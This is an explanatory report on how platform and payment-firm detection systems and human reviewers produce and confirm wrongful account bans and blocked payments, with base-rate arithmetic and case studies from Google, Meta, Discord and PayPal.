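# Wrongful account bans and blocked payments: why human reviewers confirm what the machine flags

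## How a flag becomes a ban

Online platforms, marketplaces, banks and payment firms use software to flag accounts, posts and payments that may break a rule. A flag on something that broke no rule is a wrong flag, or false positive. Companies expect some wrong flags, and many employ human reviewers to decide whether a flag is right. In many documented cases, the reviewer left a wrong flag in place, which this report calls a confirmation, and sometimes later reviewers did the same. The evidence is incomplete because companies often don't disclose exactly what triggered a flag or whether a human reviewed it, so people who lose their accounts have to guess the trigger.

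An invented case shows the usual order of events. A small shop on an online marketplace sells gunpowder tea, a Chinese green tea whose leaves are rolled into pellets. The marketplace bans explosives, and its filter flags the listing because "gunpowder" is on a list of related words. The listing joins a queue behind a few hundred others. A reviewer sees the product title, the listed word highlighted in yellow and the label "Explosives", and upholds the flag. The marketplace removes the listing and gives the shop's account a strike. The shop sells the same tea in two more sizes, which lead to two more strikes, and the third strike closes the account. The owner receives a notice that cites "dangerous goods" but does not mention the word "gunpowder". She appeals and explains what gunpowder tea is. A second reviewer opens the same page, which now also shows the first reviewer's decision, and rejects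 the appeal.

Systems differ most in when, if ever, a person gets involved. Microsoft's *Content review* lists blocking known hateful words in a Gamertag, an Xbox player's public name, among the steps that may happen without human review. Meta acknowledges that a person may never see a post that a user reports, because its software acts alone when it can analyse the content. At Google, models remove some ads outright, and trained staff review those where the decision depends on context. The staff's decisions then become training data for the models, according to Google's *About enforcement procedures for repeat violations*. A reviewer who upholds a wrong flag may therefore also help train the next model to make the same error.

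### What each detector has to go on

A keyword filter flags any text that contains a listed word, whatever the word means in context. Reddit's AutoModerator works similarly, flagging or holding back posts that match a predefined pattern (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025, *Think about it like you're a firefighter*). A filter that lists "gunpowder" will also flag "gunpowder tea" unless somebody has written an exception. But the company can always find out which word triggered the filter, even if it never tells the customer.

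Name screening compares customers and payments with lists of sanctioned people, companies and places. Because names arrive misspelled, abbreviated or converted from another alphabet, banks use fuzzy matching, which produces a hit when a name's spelling, pattern or sound is close to that of a name on the list. Banks also commonly screen free text, such as a payment's reference line, according to *Sanctions Screening Guidance* from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks. A word in that line can therefore stop the payment.

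One common fuzzy method counts the characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other. Allen and Hatfield (2025) give examples of this going wrong in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper. If the listed name is "Mellat Insurance Company", then "Mellat Ins. Co." is the same firm and "Mellot Insurance Corp." is a different one. But the same firm's name is 11 edits from the listed name, and the different firm's is only 5. When the edits are divided by the 24 characters of the listed name and converted to a scale on which 100 means identical, the true match scores 54 and the false one 79. Software that spells out abbreviations first will fix the true match's low score, but "Mellot" will still be only one letter away from "Mellat".

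Allen and Hatfield found that, across their whole test set, four standard fuzzy methods gave near-misses and true matches about the same average score. Large language models separated the two far better. They produced 92 percent fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method, but ran more than ten thousand times slower than the fuzzy methods, so Allen and Hatfield propose using them only for doubtful cases. The test covered organisations and street addresses, and a language model had helped write the variations. It did not cover individuals, so it doesn't show how well the models would do for a customer who shares a name with someone on a list.

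Settling that customer's case takes information beyond the name. The public search tool of OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, applies fuzzy logic only to the name field, according to OFAC's *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021). OFAC's instructions for handling a hit say that a match is not valid if only one of two or more names matches. Otherwise, the bank should compare details such as address, nationality, passport and date of birth, and get more information if many of them are missing. Some software does part of this comparison before a person sees the hit. The current algorithm described in OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm* lowers the score when country, birth date, gender or address disagree.

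A classifier is a model that scores each item on how likely it is to break a rule. Developers usually train it on examples that people have already labelled. The company then sets a threshold, and anything that scores above it gets a flag or an automatic penalty. A decent classifier would probably let the tea listing through, because it would also use the rest of the text, such as the brewing instructions and the price per 100 grams. But facts outside the item cannot affect the score unless the company feeds them in separately. Meta's *How review teams work* gives the example of bullying, which often depends on the relationship between two people. Such posts go to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge.

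Companies use two techniques to detect illegal images, and they fail in different ways. For pictures already known to be illegal, software computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, and compares it with the fingerprints in a database. A match means that the picture is the same, or nearly the same, as one somebody has already judged. The match can still be wrong if the database entry is wrong, and it doesn't show why a person has the picture. A news report and a piece of propaganda, for example, may contain the same frame. New pictures, such as a parent's photograph of a child in the bath, have no fingerprint on file, so only a classifier can find them, by estimating what they show. Google uses hash matching for known child sexual abuse material and classifiers for images nobody has catalogued. By Google's account, people review everything in the new category before the company acts on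 it, so if Google followed that procedure, a person approved any wrong ban over a new image.

### The reviewer's screen

What a reviewer can correct depends on the information they see. The open-source review tool Coop is a fair example of the better review screens. Its manual, ROOST's *Manual Review & Enforcement*, describes a page that shows the flagged item, the source of and reason for the report, the number of reports, the policy text, the account behind the item and other content from the same user. The reviewer picks from a list of actions, and a manager can hide some of them, such as permanent bans, in a first-pass queue. The next job then loads automatically.

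Other tools also show moderators the AI's verdict. Khoros' *AI Moderation* describes forum software whose main queue has a column for that verdict, with entries such as "Spam (90%)", and moderators can click to read the AI's reasoning in plain language. The verdict and percentage also appear on the appeal screen, beside the user's explanation. The manual suggests that moderators consider rejecting an appeal when confidence is above 85 percent, the reasoning is clear and the user's context does not address the violation. It also lists obvious false positives, such as technical jargon, among the grounds for approving an appeal. Still, the moderator starts from the verdict under appeal, and experiments have often found that people lean towards a machine's answer.

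The design of the review tool can also lead reviewers to confirm a wrong flag. Meta's reviewers have a tool that highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations. This saves time when the word is the offence, but in the tea listing it would draw the reviewer's attention to the one word that misleads. Stream, a vendor of moderation software, shows the user's previous violations on the dashboard with the score and advises that repeat offenders are more likely to need stronger action. If one of those violations was a wrong flag that a reviewer confirmed, it counts as evidence for the next flag.

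What review tools leave out is harder to document than what they show, but moderators' habits give some idea of it. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan surveyed 110 volunteer moderators on Reddit, who together look after more than 400 communities. Most of them regularly left the review queue to look up the surrounding conversation, the user's history or earlier moderation decisions, even though Reddit had added panels meant to make this unnecessary. These volunteers know their communities, and the survey doesn't establish that a contractor working through a company-wide queue could or would do the same. Banks' written standard is stricter. The Wolfsberg Group wants the application to present all relevant data from both the bank and the sanctions list, and to record the reviewer's reasons. Neither the Coop nor the Khoros manual describes any display of how many recent flags under the same rule turned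 out to be wrong, though that may be the most useful information of all.

### Strikes and one-offence bans

A confirmed flag leads to a penalty in one of two ways. Under a strike system, penalties grow with each violation. For 15 of its policies, Google Ads gives one warning and then up to three strikes. The first strike stops all ads for at least three days, the second for at least seven, and the third suspends the account. According to Meta's *Counting strikes*, most first strikes on its platforms bring only a warning, and strikes expire after a year. The other way is a ban for a single severe offence. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, calls this "one and done". The Board upheld the ban, on an account that had threatened a journalist, but criticised how Meta explains its rules. One Meta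 page listed a 30-day restriction at five strikes, and another listed it at ten.

Meta's *Disabling accounts* allows the company to disable an account over signals as minor as liking or saving violating content, or belonging to a group that Meta has removed for serious violations. Under its published rules, Google Ads suspends an advertiser immediately and without warning for an "egregious" violation, then allows at least six months to appeal.

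Strike systems make wrong flags hard to count afterwards, because advertisers can acknowledge strikes they didn't deserve. An advertiser with a first or second strike can appeal while its ads stay off, or can "acknowledge" the strike by signing a form affirming that it has removed the offending ads. John Horn, whose firm sells help with suspensions, describes one such case in Search Engine Land's *Google Ads’ three-strikes system*. His client sold unsharpened ceremonial swords for dress uniforms, which Google's weapons policy permits. Google issued a warning and then a strike, and it denied two appeals. The client finally acknowledged the strike to get the ads running again, in effect admitting to a violation that, by Horn's account, had never happened. Horn gives only the seller's side, and he doesn't say what triggered the warning or whether a person read either appeal.

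The Oversight Board received eligible comments from more than 750 people. Many complained of bans they could not understand, and some said their appeals were rejected within moments. Such fast rejections suggest automation but do not prove it. The Board said an appeal is not effective if the same decision goes through the same automated process with the same inputs.

### Why most flags can be wrong

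How much work the reviewer has to do depends on the base rate, which is the share of all items that break the rule, and on precision, which is the share of flagged items that actually break it. When breaches are rare, even an accurate detector usually does not have high precision.

Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts, of which 10,000 are in breach, a base rate of 0.1 percent. Its detector catches 95 percent of the accounts in breach and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the other 9,990,000. That produces 9,500 correct flags and 49,950 wrong ones. The detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is therefore 9,500 out of 59,450, or about 16 percent.

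In general, with base rate *b*, catch rate *c* and wrong-flag rate *w*:

precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*w*)

The table changes one thing at a time. The rates for the higher threshold are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Setting | Right flags | Wrong flags | Breaches missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9,500 | 49,950 | 500 | 16% |
| Base rate of 1% (100,000 accounts in breach) | 95,000 | 49,500 | 5,000 | 66% |
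| Higher threshold: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.05% | 8,000 | 4,995 | 2,000 | 62% |

The first and second rows show the same detector applied to different populations. A company can get some of this benefit by running the detector on a narrower group where breaches are more common. Raising the threshold also helps, but the detector then misses four times as many breaches. When Allen and Hatfield raised the threshold of their fuzzy matchers from 80 to 95, precision improved but the share of true matches caught fell steeply. A bank that faces penalties for each sanctioned payment it lets through has a clear reason to keep the threshold low and have staff sort through the flags.

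The same arithmetic can be used to test the reviewers. Someone who decided every case in the first row correctly would clear 84 percent of the queue. If reviewers instead confirm half of it, at least 20,225 of their confirmations are wrong, however careful each one looked. Showing reviewers a percentage does not help unless somebody has checked it against outcomes at this base rate. A score of "90%" may describe the model's confidence and be a poor guide to the odds that the account did anything wrong.

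Reviewers can clear the other 84 percent only if they have something the detector lacked, such as the knowledge that gunpowder is also a tea, or the time to open the shop's page and find out. Companies say their reviewers supply this. Many of the users who wrote to the Oversight Board believed that no person had been involved. In the invented case, two people were involved and the shop still closed. People disagree about whether human review adds knowledge the software didn't have or just approves its guess.

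## Platform accounts banned in error and confirmed on review

Published reports of individual bans give most outsiders their closest view of how a reviewer handles a wrong flag. A complete report would say what triggered the flag, whether a person looked at it, how many times the company confirmed the ban and what finally reversed it, but hardly any published case includes all of this.

### A lifetime ad ban for a Python teacher

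Reuven Lerner teaches Python, a programming language, and Pandas, a Python tool for analysing data. In *I’m banned for life from advertising on Meta. Because I teach Python*, he describes returning to a nearly forgotten Facebook advertising account, where he had run a few unsuccessful ads years earlier, and finding that Meta had suspended it. He could see no mention of which rule he had broken. Some months later he clicked the appeal button. About 30 minutes later, Meta emailed him that it had reviewed his case and found "inauthentic behavior", and that he could never advertise on its platforms again.

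The case became known for a different explanation. A friend who also sold Python courses told Lerner that Meta had mistaken the friend for a dealer in live animals, which its rules forbid advertising. Lerner concluded that the same had happened to him. He may be right, since a keyword filter that lists "python" would treat his ads much as the invented marketplace treated gunpowder tea. But the evidence comes from the friend's ban, and the reason Meta gave Lerner has no obvious connection with animals.

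Lerner also states as fact that a bot rejected his appeal, but the speed of the reply does not prove this. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) linked to the post that October, introduced it with the words "if accurate", and pointed out that Lerner had no way to confirm his theory. Willison added that online commenters who knew such systems found the story likely.

There is better evidence that the records were lost. Three of Lerner's friends, two current Meta employees and one former, tried to help. One found that Meta kept the relevant data for only 180 days, and the suspension was more than a year old. The friend said nobody could reinstate the account because the evidence was gone. By Lerner's dates, the 180 days had probably run out before he appealed. If so, the person or system that rejected the appeal may have had little evidence except the suspension itself. The ban still stood when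 Lerner published his story.

### Photographs for a doctor

A case that began in San Francisco in February 2021 provides much better evidence of human review. The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) describes a father it calls Mark, who photographed his son's swollen groin because the child was in pain. A nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Mark's phone backed the photographs up to Google, whose classifier for previously unknown abuse images flagged them. Two days after he took them, Google disabled his account. He appealed, explaining that his son had an infection, and a few days later Google rejected the appeal without giving a reason.

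Google had also reported him, as the law requires, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. San Francisco police obtained a search warrant for everything in his account. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred" but could not reach Mark, because the ban had cut off his email and his Google phone service. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter that December. He appealed again, this time with the police report, and Google refused again. The company later deleted the account permanently, according to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*. Mark considered suing but decided it was probably not worth the $7,000 cost.

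The New York Times reported that a Google moderator "would have reviewed" the photographs after the software flagged them, which describes the company's procedure more than what happened in this case. But Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, said that reviewers had not detected a rash or redness in the photographs, which is strong evidence that people at Google looked at them and confirmed the flag. A later review of the account also found a video from six months earlier, of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, that Google considered problematic. Mark didn't remember the video and could no longer open it, though he thought it sounded like a family moment with his wife and son.

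Google had consulted paediatricians so that its reviewers would recognise medical conditions in photographs, but the boy's symptom was swelling, which a check for rash or redness could easily miss. More importantly, the best evidence of a medical purpose was in the nurse's request and the messages to the clinic, not in the picture. The day after Mark's trouble began, Google flagged a father in Houston who had photographed his son's infection at a paediatrician's request. A detective quickly cleared him after seeing his messages with the paediatrician. Google kept his account closed too, and a customer support representative told him that he had broken the rules of its chat service by sending the pictures to his wife.

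A Google spokesperson said the company stood by both decisions. The reporter, who had seen Mark's photographs, thought the decision to flag them was understandable given what they showed. But Google also told Gizmodo that it follows US law in defining abuse material (*Google Flagged Parents’ Photos of Sick Children as Sexual Abuse*), which makes the police finding hard to dismiss. An investigator's conclusion is not a court ruling, but Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor who writes about these crimes, agreed that medical images are not abuse material.

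In the same statement, Google said that its team reviews every appeal. If that was true in Mark's case, people confirmed his ban three times, and the last time they had a police report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, blamed Google's employees as well as its software. It also noted that the two fathers' cases came within a day of each other. That could be a coincidence, or the classifier or the review process could have been working unusually badly that week.

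### A correct detection and a wrong ban

Mark Russo, an independent developer, was building an app to detect nudity in images on a user's own device. To test it, he unpacked NudeNet, a public dataset of more than 700,000 images that many academic papers cite, in his Google Drive. He did not know that it contained child sexual abuse material, which Google's software correctly flagged. Google banned his account on 31 July 2025, and he lost his email and the Google services that ran his apps and earned him advertising money. He appealed the same day, naming the dataset and explaining that he had believed it contained only adult content. Google upheld the ban and then rejected a second appeal, according to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*.

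Russo reported the dataset to child-protection organisations. Analysts used image matching and manual checks and found nearly 680 images that they knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful, according to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. That is about one image in a thousand. The dataset had been available on an academic file-sharing site since June 2019, and the site removed it after the Centre's notice.

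Russo stayed locked out for months. After 404 Media asked about the case, Google investigated again and reinstated him. A spokesperson said that Google had detected abuse material in the account but that "the review should have determined that the user's upload was non-malicious". Companies rarely say so plainly that a review was at fault. The statement does not establish that a person carried out the review, although Google's earlier claim that its team reads every appeal would imply that one did. It also leaves unclear whether a hash match or a classifier found the images.

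Lack of information is a weak explanation for these confirmations. The open question was why Russo had the files, and his first appeal answered it by naming a dataset that anyone could look up. Perhaps the reviewer never saw the explanation, or saw it but had no authority to consider intent, or perhaps nobody read it at all. Google's statement is compatible with all three possibilities, and each would need a different remedy.

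### Meta's bans of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 more than 500 people contacted the BBC about accounts they said Meta had wrongly banned, and many of them had lost Instagram accounts over alleged breaches of its child sexual exploitation policy. In the cases described in the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*, Meta never told the users which post was the problem. A 21-year-old Texan, whom the BBC calls Lucia, wondered whether it was a picture of herself and a friend of the same age in bikini tops, because she thought they looked younger than they were. Meta restored her account about seven hours after the BBC raised it, and gave no explanation. The company acknowledged a fault affecting Facebook Groups that June but denied any wider problem on Facebook or Instagram.

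In May, Instagram banned a former teacher in London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, for allegedly breaching its child exploitation policy. He appealed for about a month. The BBC "understands" that a human moderator checked the case again in June and decided that he had broken the rule. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account and emailed him, "We're sorry we've got this wrong". Hours after the BBC put questions to Meta's press office, Instagram banned him again, and he also lost his Facebook account. Facebook restored his account two days later, but Instagram did not.

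If the BBC's information is right, a person at Meta confirmed a ban that the company later called a mistake. The BBC does not say how it knows, and Meta would not comment. What the moderator saw is also unknown, so the case doesn't show whether the moderator was careless, or careful but misled by the information on the screen.

Other users got their accounts back only after journalists contacted Meta. Megan Conte, a Canadian history teacher, reached a person at Meta after several days of trying, but still didn't get her account back. Meta acted and apologised after the Canadian broadcaster CBC contacted it, according to The Independent. In Australia, Meta permanently disabled the business account of Madison Archer, a beautician, after she posted a video of herself with her daughter. Meta turned down the appeal she sent minutes later. It apologised and restored the account after ABC News got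 in touch, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026). Archer was sure that no human could have reviewed the video and found child exploitation in it, but Mark's case gives reason to doubt that.

These users also could not appeal an account ban to the Oversight Board, which is outside Meta's own system. Until its 2026 pilot case, the Board could review decisions on individual posts but not on whole accounts, according to its *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*.

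Ordinary appeals worked for some people. Knowles (2026), in *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'*, followed four account holders in and around Chicago whom Meta had accused under the same policy. Natalie Martinez appealed and had her accounts back in three days. One man's appeal also succeeded, but it took three months. Michael Calabro, a photographer whose pages Meta disabled in October 2025, could not get them back until late January, after the television station took up his case. Jenna Shelton, whose accounts Meta also disabled in October, was still waiting. Meta did not answer when the station asked whether it uses AI to look for violations.

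Martinez, like Ryan, then lost her account a second time and had to appeal again to recover it. Repeat bans suggest that restoring an account doesn't always fix whatever caused the flag. If the same photograph is still on the page and nobody has marked it as harmless in the detection software, the software can flag it again. Meta has not explained either case, so this is a guess. Some repeat bans clearly have other causes. Meta restored one influencer's account and banned him again days later over copyright.

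By 2026, prominent cases also involved accusations of fraud. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English to nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta told her that the decision was final and that it would delete all her information. The New York Times reported the case in July, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026). Meta never identified the offending post, so there isn't even a guess from the Hansons about what triggered the flag.

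In late April, Meta's software suspended the 45,000-follower Facebook page of *Gazeta de Vargem Grande*, a small Brazilian newspaper, after flagging three of its job listings as fraudulent. The newspaper's managers said they had verified the jobs with the employers before publication, according to LatAm Journalism Review's *Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine*. A reviewer with only the text of a listing would have had trouble telling a real vacancy from a fake one, but a phone call to the employer would probably have settled the question.

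Some bans may also have started with a real violation by someone else. Athenia Rodney, who runs JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken them over, according to The Next Web. If the hackers posted something illegal, the software may have flagged the post correctly, even though Meta was wrong to hold Rodney responsible. She sent in identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until The New York Times intervened.

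Jasmine Ault of Toronto suspects something similar. In *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human*, Karadeglija (2026) reported for The Canadian Press that Ault had lost a Facebook account holding 20 years of memories and could reach only AI chatbots. According to SmarterArticles, which draws on the same reporting, Ault had found suspicious login attempts from shortly before the ban. She told CBC that Meta closed her appeal within minutes. She then paid for Meta Verified, a subscription she believed would get her human support, and got another chatbot. Nobody outside Meta knows why it closed the account.

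It is hard to tell whether people read these appeals, because news outlets describe Meta's own announcements differently. In March 2026 Meta announced plans to rely more on AI and less on outside contractors. The Next Web reported that the AI would also handle appeals. But according to Notebookcheck's *Instagram* (2026), Meta promised in the same announcement that people would still lead on the most critical decisions, such as appeals against account suspensions. Meta's spokesman said that its new tools make fewer mistakes than staff, and he attributed the bans of all five accounts that The New York Times had raised to older tools. His explanation of the bans does not show who or what turned down the appeals.

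### Discord's reviewers got it right

In 2026, thousands of people lost their accounts on Discord, a chat service with more than 200 million monthly users, even though, according to the company, its reviewers had cleared them. Discord's software flags uploaded images that are similar to known harmful material. The system is then supposed to stop the user from uploading temporarily while a member of staff reviews the flag. A bug made it ban the account instead, and kept the ban in place after reviewers cleared the account. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) quotes a statement in which Discord put the number at around 8,200 accounts from May 2026 onwards, plus 200 over a single weekend in July.

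Users noticed that people were losing accounts after posting chessboards, Minecraft inventories and other pictures with grids. Discord's co-founder Stanislav Vishnevskiy confirmed this, but only for the roughly 200 weekend bans. He attributed the other 8,000 to "other benign images". His explanation contradicts the popular story that Discord banned 8,000 people over grids.

Accounts of the human role also conflict. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026), the flags bypassed human review. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) calls it hard to imagine a reviewer deciding that a Minecraft inventory deserved a ban. Discord's explanation is that no reviewer made that decision. Nobody outside the company has verified this, and Discord had an obvious interest in saying that its staff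 had judged correctly. Users also attached a note to Discord's post disputing its claim that it had restored everyone.

If Discord's account is accurate, better reviewers would not have helped, because their decisions had no effect on the bans. A banned user could not easily have told this apart from a reviewer upholding the flag, since the account stayed closed either way. Some apparent confirmations at other companies could have a similar cause. The bug lasted about two months, although a simple comparison of the accounts staff had cleared with those still banned should have exposed it in that time. Discord acknowledged that it "should have caught this sooner".

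### Google's mistake of November 2026

On 28 November 2026 a developer who goes by Noah posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account. This happened while he was trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool. Many developers concluded that they could lose their email and photographs by using Google's AI, and several said they would not use it with their main accounts. Noah got his account back within a day. Google called the ban "a mistake on our part" and blamed automated systems that look for hijacked accounts (Sharma, *A Google account ban just went viral*, 2026). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, also said that account security signals, not Antigravity, had caused the lockout (IANS, *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity*, 2026).

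Google and Noah gave several explanations for the short-lived ban. Google's original notice said that the account seemed to be one of several used together to break its policies, and that a bot might have created it. Noah first blamed Antigravity. *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* (Faisal, 2026) reported that after Google restored the account, he attributed the ban to a long period of inactivity followed by the activation of a trial. Google's public statement was about hijacking and abuse in general. These explanations may partly overlap, since a dormant account that suddenly becomes active could look hijacked or automated. Still, the cause Google later gave differed from those in its notice and Noah's first post.

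No published report of Noah's case mentions a failed appeal or a reviewer who upheld the ban, so the case is evidence that the flag was wrong, but not that a reviewer confirmed it. Noah also had help that few users get. Millions of people saw his post, and Logan Kilpatrick, who works at Google DeepMind, publicly promised a fix. Google said it would let more people recover suspended accounts themselves by verifying a code sent to their phones. That should help when it is unclear whether the user owns the account, but it would not have helped Mark or Russo, whose identity was never in doubt.

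### What the press cases leave out

The table sorts the main cases by the evidence that a person reviewed them. "Documented" means the company described what its reviewers saw. "Claimed" covers weaker statements by a company or news outlet that a person reviewed the case, including general claims about procedure.

| Human review | Case | Confirmations reported | What reversed the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
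| Documented | Mark, Google | 3: the first review and two appeals | Nothing |
| Claimed | Ryan, Meta | At least 1 | Meta restored the account, then banned it again |
| Claimed | Russo, Google | 2 | A reporter's inquiry |
| Claimed | About 8,400 Discord accounts | None; staff cleared them | Discord fixed the bug and lifted the bans |
| Unknown | Lerner, Meta | 1 | Nothing by the time he wrote |
| Unknown | Hanson, Meta | 1 | Nothing reported by July 2026 |
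| Unknown | Ault, Meta | 1 | Nothing reported by October 2026 |
| Unknown | Noah, Google | None | Google, within a day of a viral post |

Mark's case shows that people can confirm a flag of this kind and keep confirming it after the police have cleared the user, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Meta announced in July 2025 that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children, and more than 36,000 people had signed a petition against wrongful bans by the time of the BBC's report. Dividing one number by the other would not give an error rate, because people can sign without having lost an account, the petition covers bans of every kind, and some of those who lost accounts will have broken the rules and denied it.

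Meta frequently overturned bans when the BBC raised them, but these reversals are also weak evidence that a large share of all its bans are wrong. Reporters choose the cases that seem most clearly mistaken, and a press office has reasons to settle a complaint quickly whatever its merits. The apology Ryan received is good evidence of an error, but the evidence is weaker for Lucia, who got her account back without comment.

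The most serious gap in a collection of press cases is that it will contain very few flags that reviewers rejected, however common those are. When a reviewer rejects a flag before any penalty, the user may never learn that it existed, and newspapers have nothing to report. Figures for LinkedIn, cited by EFF, are a rare record of such rejections. In the second half of 2021, LinkedIn matched files from 75 accounts in the EU with known abuse material, and manual review confirmed only 31 of them.

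## Payments and customers stopped by a word or a name

Payment firms match words and names because a government can fine them for letting a prohibited payment through, even by accident. In the United States, OFAC can penalise a firm that neither knew nor had reason to know that a payment was prohibited, a standard called strict liability. In January 2025 the maximum civil penalty for one violation of the main sanctions law was $377,700, according to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026). OFAC does not prescribe one compliance programme for every firm, but it may reduce a penalty if the firm's programme was sensible.

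If a firm checks a possible match and finds it is false, it can process the payment. If the payment is prohibited but no sanctioned person has an interest in the money, the firm rejects it. If a sanctioned person does have an interest, the firm usually has to block the money, which means freezing it in a separate account and telling OFAC within 10 business days.

An innocent customer is much better off with a rejection than a block. If a firm blocks someone's money by mistake, that person is supposed to apply to OFAC for a licence to release it. OFAC suggests clearing up a mistaken match by sending the firm a screenshot of the sanctions search results and an identity document that shows the differences. This helps only customers who know that a name caused the problem.

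### PayPal's 2015 settlement

In March 2015 PayPal agreed to pay $7,658,300 to settle its potential liability for 486 payments totaling about $43,934. OFAC's *Enforcement Information for March 25, 2015* (2015) describes failures by both software and staff. For several years, PayPal did not screen payments while processing them. It let through payments that mentioned "Cuba", "Tehran" or "Khartoum", for example, and others that involved two listed terrorist groups. A crude keyword filter would have caught many of these payments.

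The staff's failure concerned one customer, Kursad Zafer Cire, whom the State Department had sanctioned in January 2009 under an order against people who spread weapons of mass destruction and their supporters. PayPal's filter was not working properly and missed him for about six months. It then correctly flagged his account five times between July and November 2009. Each time, a different employee dismissed the alert without asking for more information, contrary to PayPal's procedures.

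The filter flagged Cire again in February 2013. This time an employee followed the procedure, restricting the account and asking for documents. Cire's passport showed the same date and place of birth as the sanctions list, but the employee cleared him anyway, apparently misunderstanding why the filter had flagged him. PayPal blocked the account that April, after the seventh flag.

OFAC starts its calculation with a base penalty, which it can then adjust. The table shows how unevenly PayPal's base penalty fell.

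| Subject of the payments | Payments | Value | Base penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba | 98 | $19,344.89 | $9,672.45 |
| Iran | 125 | $8,257.66 | $4,129 |
| Listed terrorist groups | 94 | $5,925.27 | $2,984.88 |
| Sudan | 33 | $3,314.43 | $1,657 |
| Cire's account | 136 | $7,091.77 | $17,000,000 |
| Total | 486 | about $43,934 | $17,018,443 |

For most of the payments, the base penalty was about half of the money involved. Cire's payments averaged $52, but the base penalty for each was $125,000. OFAC had classed them as egregious, partly because the filter had missed him at first and employees had cleared his name six times. When a firm reports an egregious case itself, the base penalty is half the legal maximum, according to Mondaq, a legal commentary site, in its account of a later settlement. If OFAC had treated Cire's payments like the others, their base penalty would have totaled roughly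 $3,500.

Six PayPal employees in a row overruled the software when it was right, which is the opposite mistake from the one made by the Google reviewers who confirmed Mark's ban. This is good evidence that reviewers don't simply follow the software. As in some of the platform bans, nobody involved in the first five dismissals asked for the information that could have settled the question. But the settlement also gave every payment firm a reason to fear wrongly clearing a flag much more than wrongly stopping a payment.

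Regulators have continued to press firms over sanctions screening. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority examined more than 150 firms and found that weaknesses in screening and alerts were the most common causes of sanctions breaches, according to Global Trade Review's *FCA fires warning over sanctions screening following industry probe*.

### The tardigrade ornament

In September 2020 Archie McPhee, a novelty shop in Seattle, began selling a glittery Christmas ornament of a tardigrade, a microscopic animal also known as a water bear. Customers who tried to pay through PayPal got a message that the transaction violated its user agreement. David Wahl, who works for the shop, told GeekWire (2020) that it had been having unexplained trouble with PayPal for months and could get no feedback. Staff worked out the cause only after PayPal told a customer that he was breaking its rules, which gave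 them a specific order to examine. Another seller, Two Photon Art, had already renamed its tardigrade pin that July.

The evidence for the trigger is unusually good because a PayPal representative pointed to an entry on the US sanctions list for Tardigrade Limited, a company in Cyprus. Vice's *PayPal Is Stalling Cute Tardigrade Merch* reports that the company belonged to Slobodan Tesic, a major Balkan arms dealer. Anyone who compared the seller's address with the listed company's would have had a strong reason to let the ornament through.

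It is less clear whether anyone made that comparison. PayPal said the word had sent the payments to manual review, and that a payment goes through if the review finds nothing suspicious. But its customers saw an outright refusal. PayPal's support staff told the shop that certain words trigger the security system and that this "cannot be overridden", according to Boing Boing's *PayPal won't run transactions referring to tardigrades* (2020). They advised changing the wording on the website, and the shop replaced "tardigrade" with "water bear" throughout the ornament's page, including the web address and hidden search tags.

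This was bad advice even for enforcing sanctions, because if a shop can get past the filter by changing a word, an arms dealer can too.

PayPal later said it had processed the payments it had stopped for review. A spokesperson also told Vice that merchants who reported the problem and passed a review would be able to sell the same items without further trouble. If so, PayPal had a way to override the filter, and its support staff either didn't know about it or couldn't use it. Techdirt's *PayPal Blocks Purchases Of Tardigrade Merchandise For Potentially Violating US Sanctions Laws* (2020) speculated that reviewers had found it safer to block the payments, or had approved flags in bulk without reading them. Either is possible, but the payments may also have been waiting for a reviewer who eventually cleared them.

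### "Iran" and "Palestine"

Earlier that year, another word had triggered a PayPal review that worked more or less as intended. Jacob Plitman, publisher of the New York magazine *Jewish Currents*, paid an editor and described the payment as "January plus Iran piece". PayPal held the money and, after a few days, asked Plitman to explain the reference to Iran. It released the payment once he did, according to Gizmodo's *PayPal Holds Payments to Magazine's Staff After Publisher Mentioned Article on Iran*.

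Plitman believed that the same flag had delayed eight other payments to his staff and contributors. PayPal said those were waiting for ordinary bank transfers to clear. Plitman couldn't remember similar delays, but PayPal's explanation is plausible. A customer who knows that a flag stopped one payment can easily blame it for unrelated delays.

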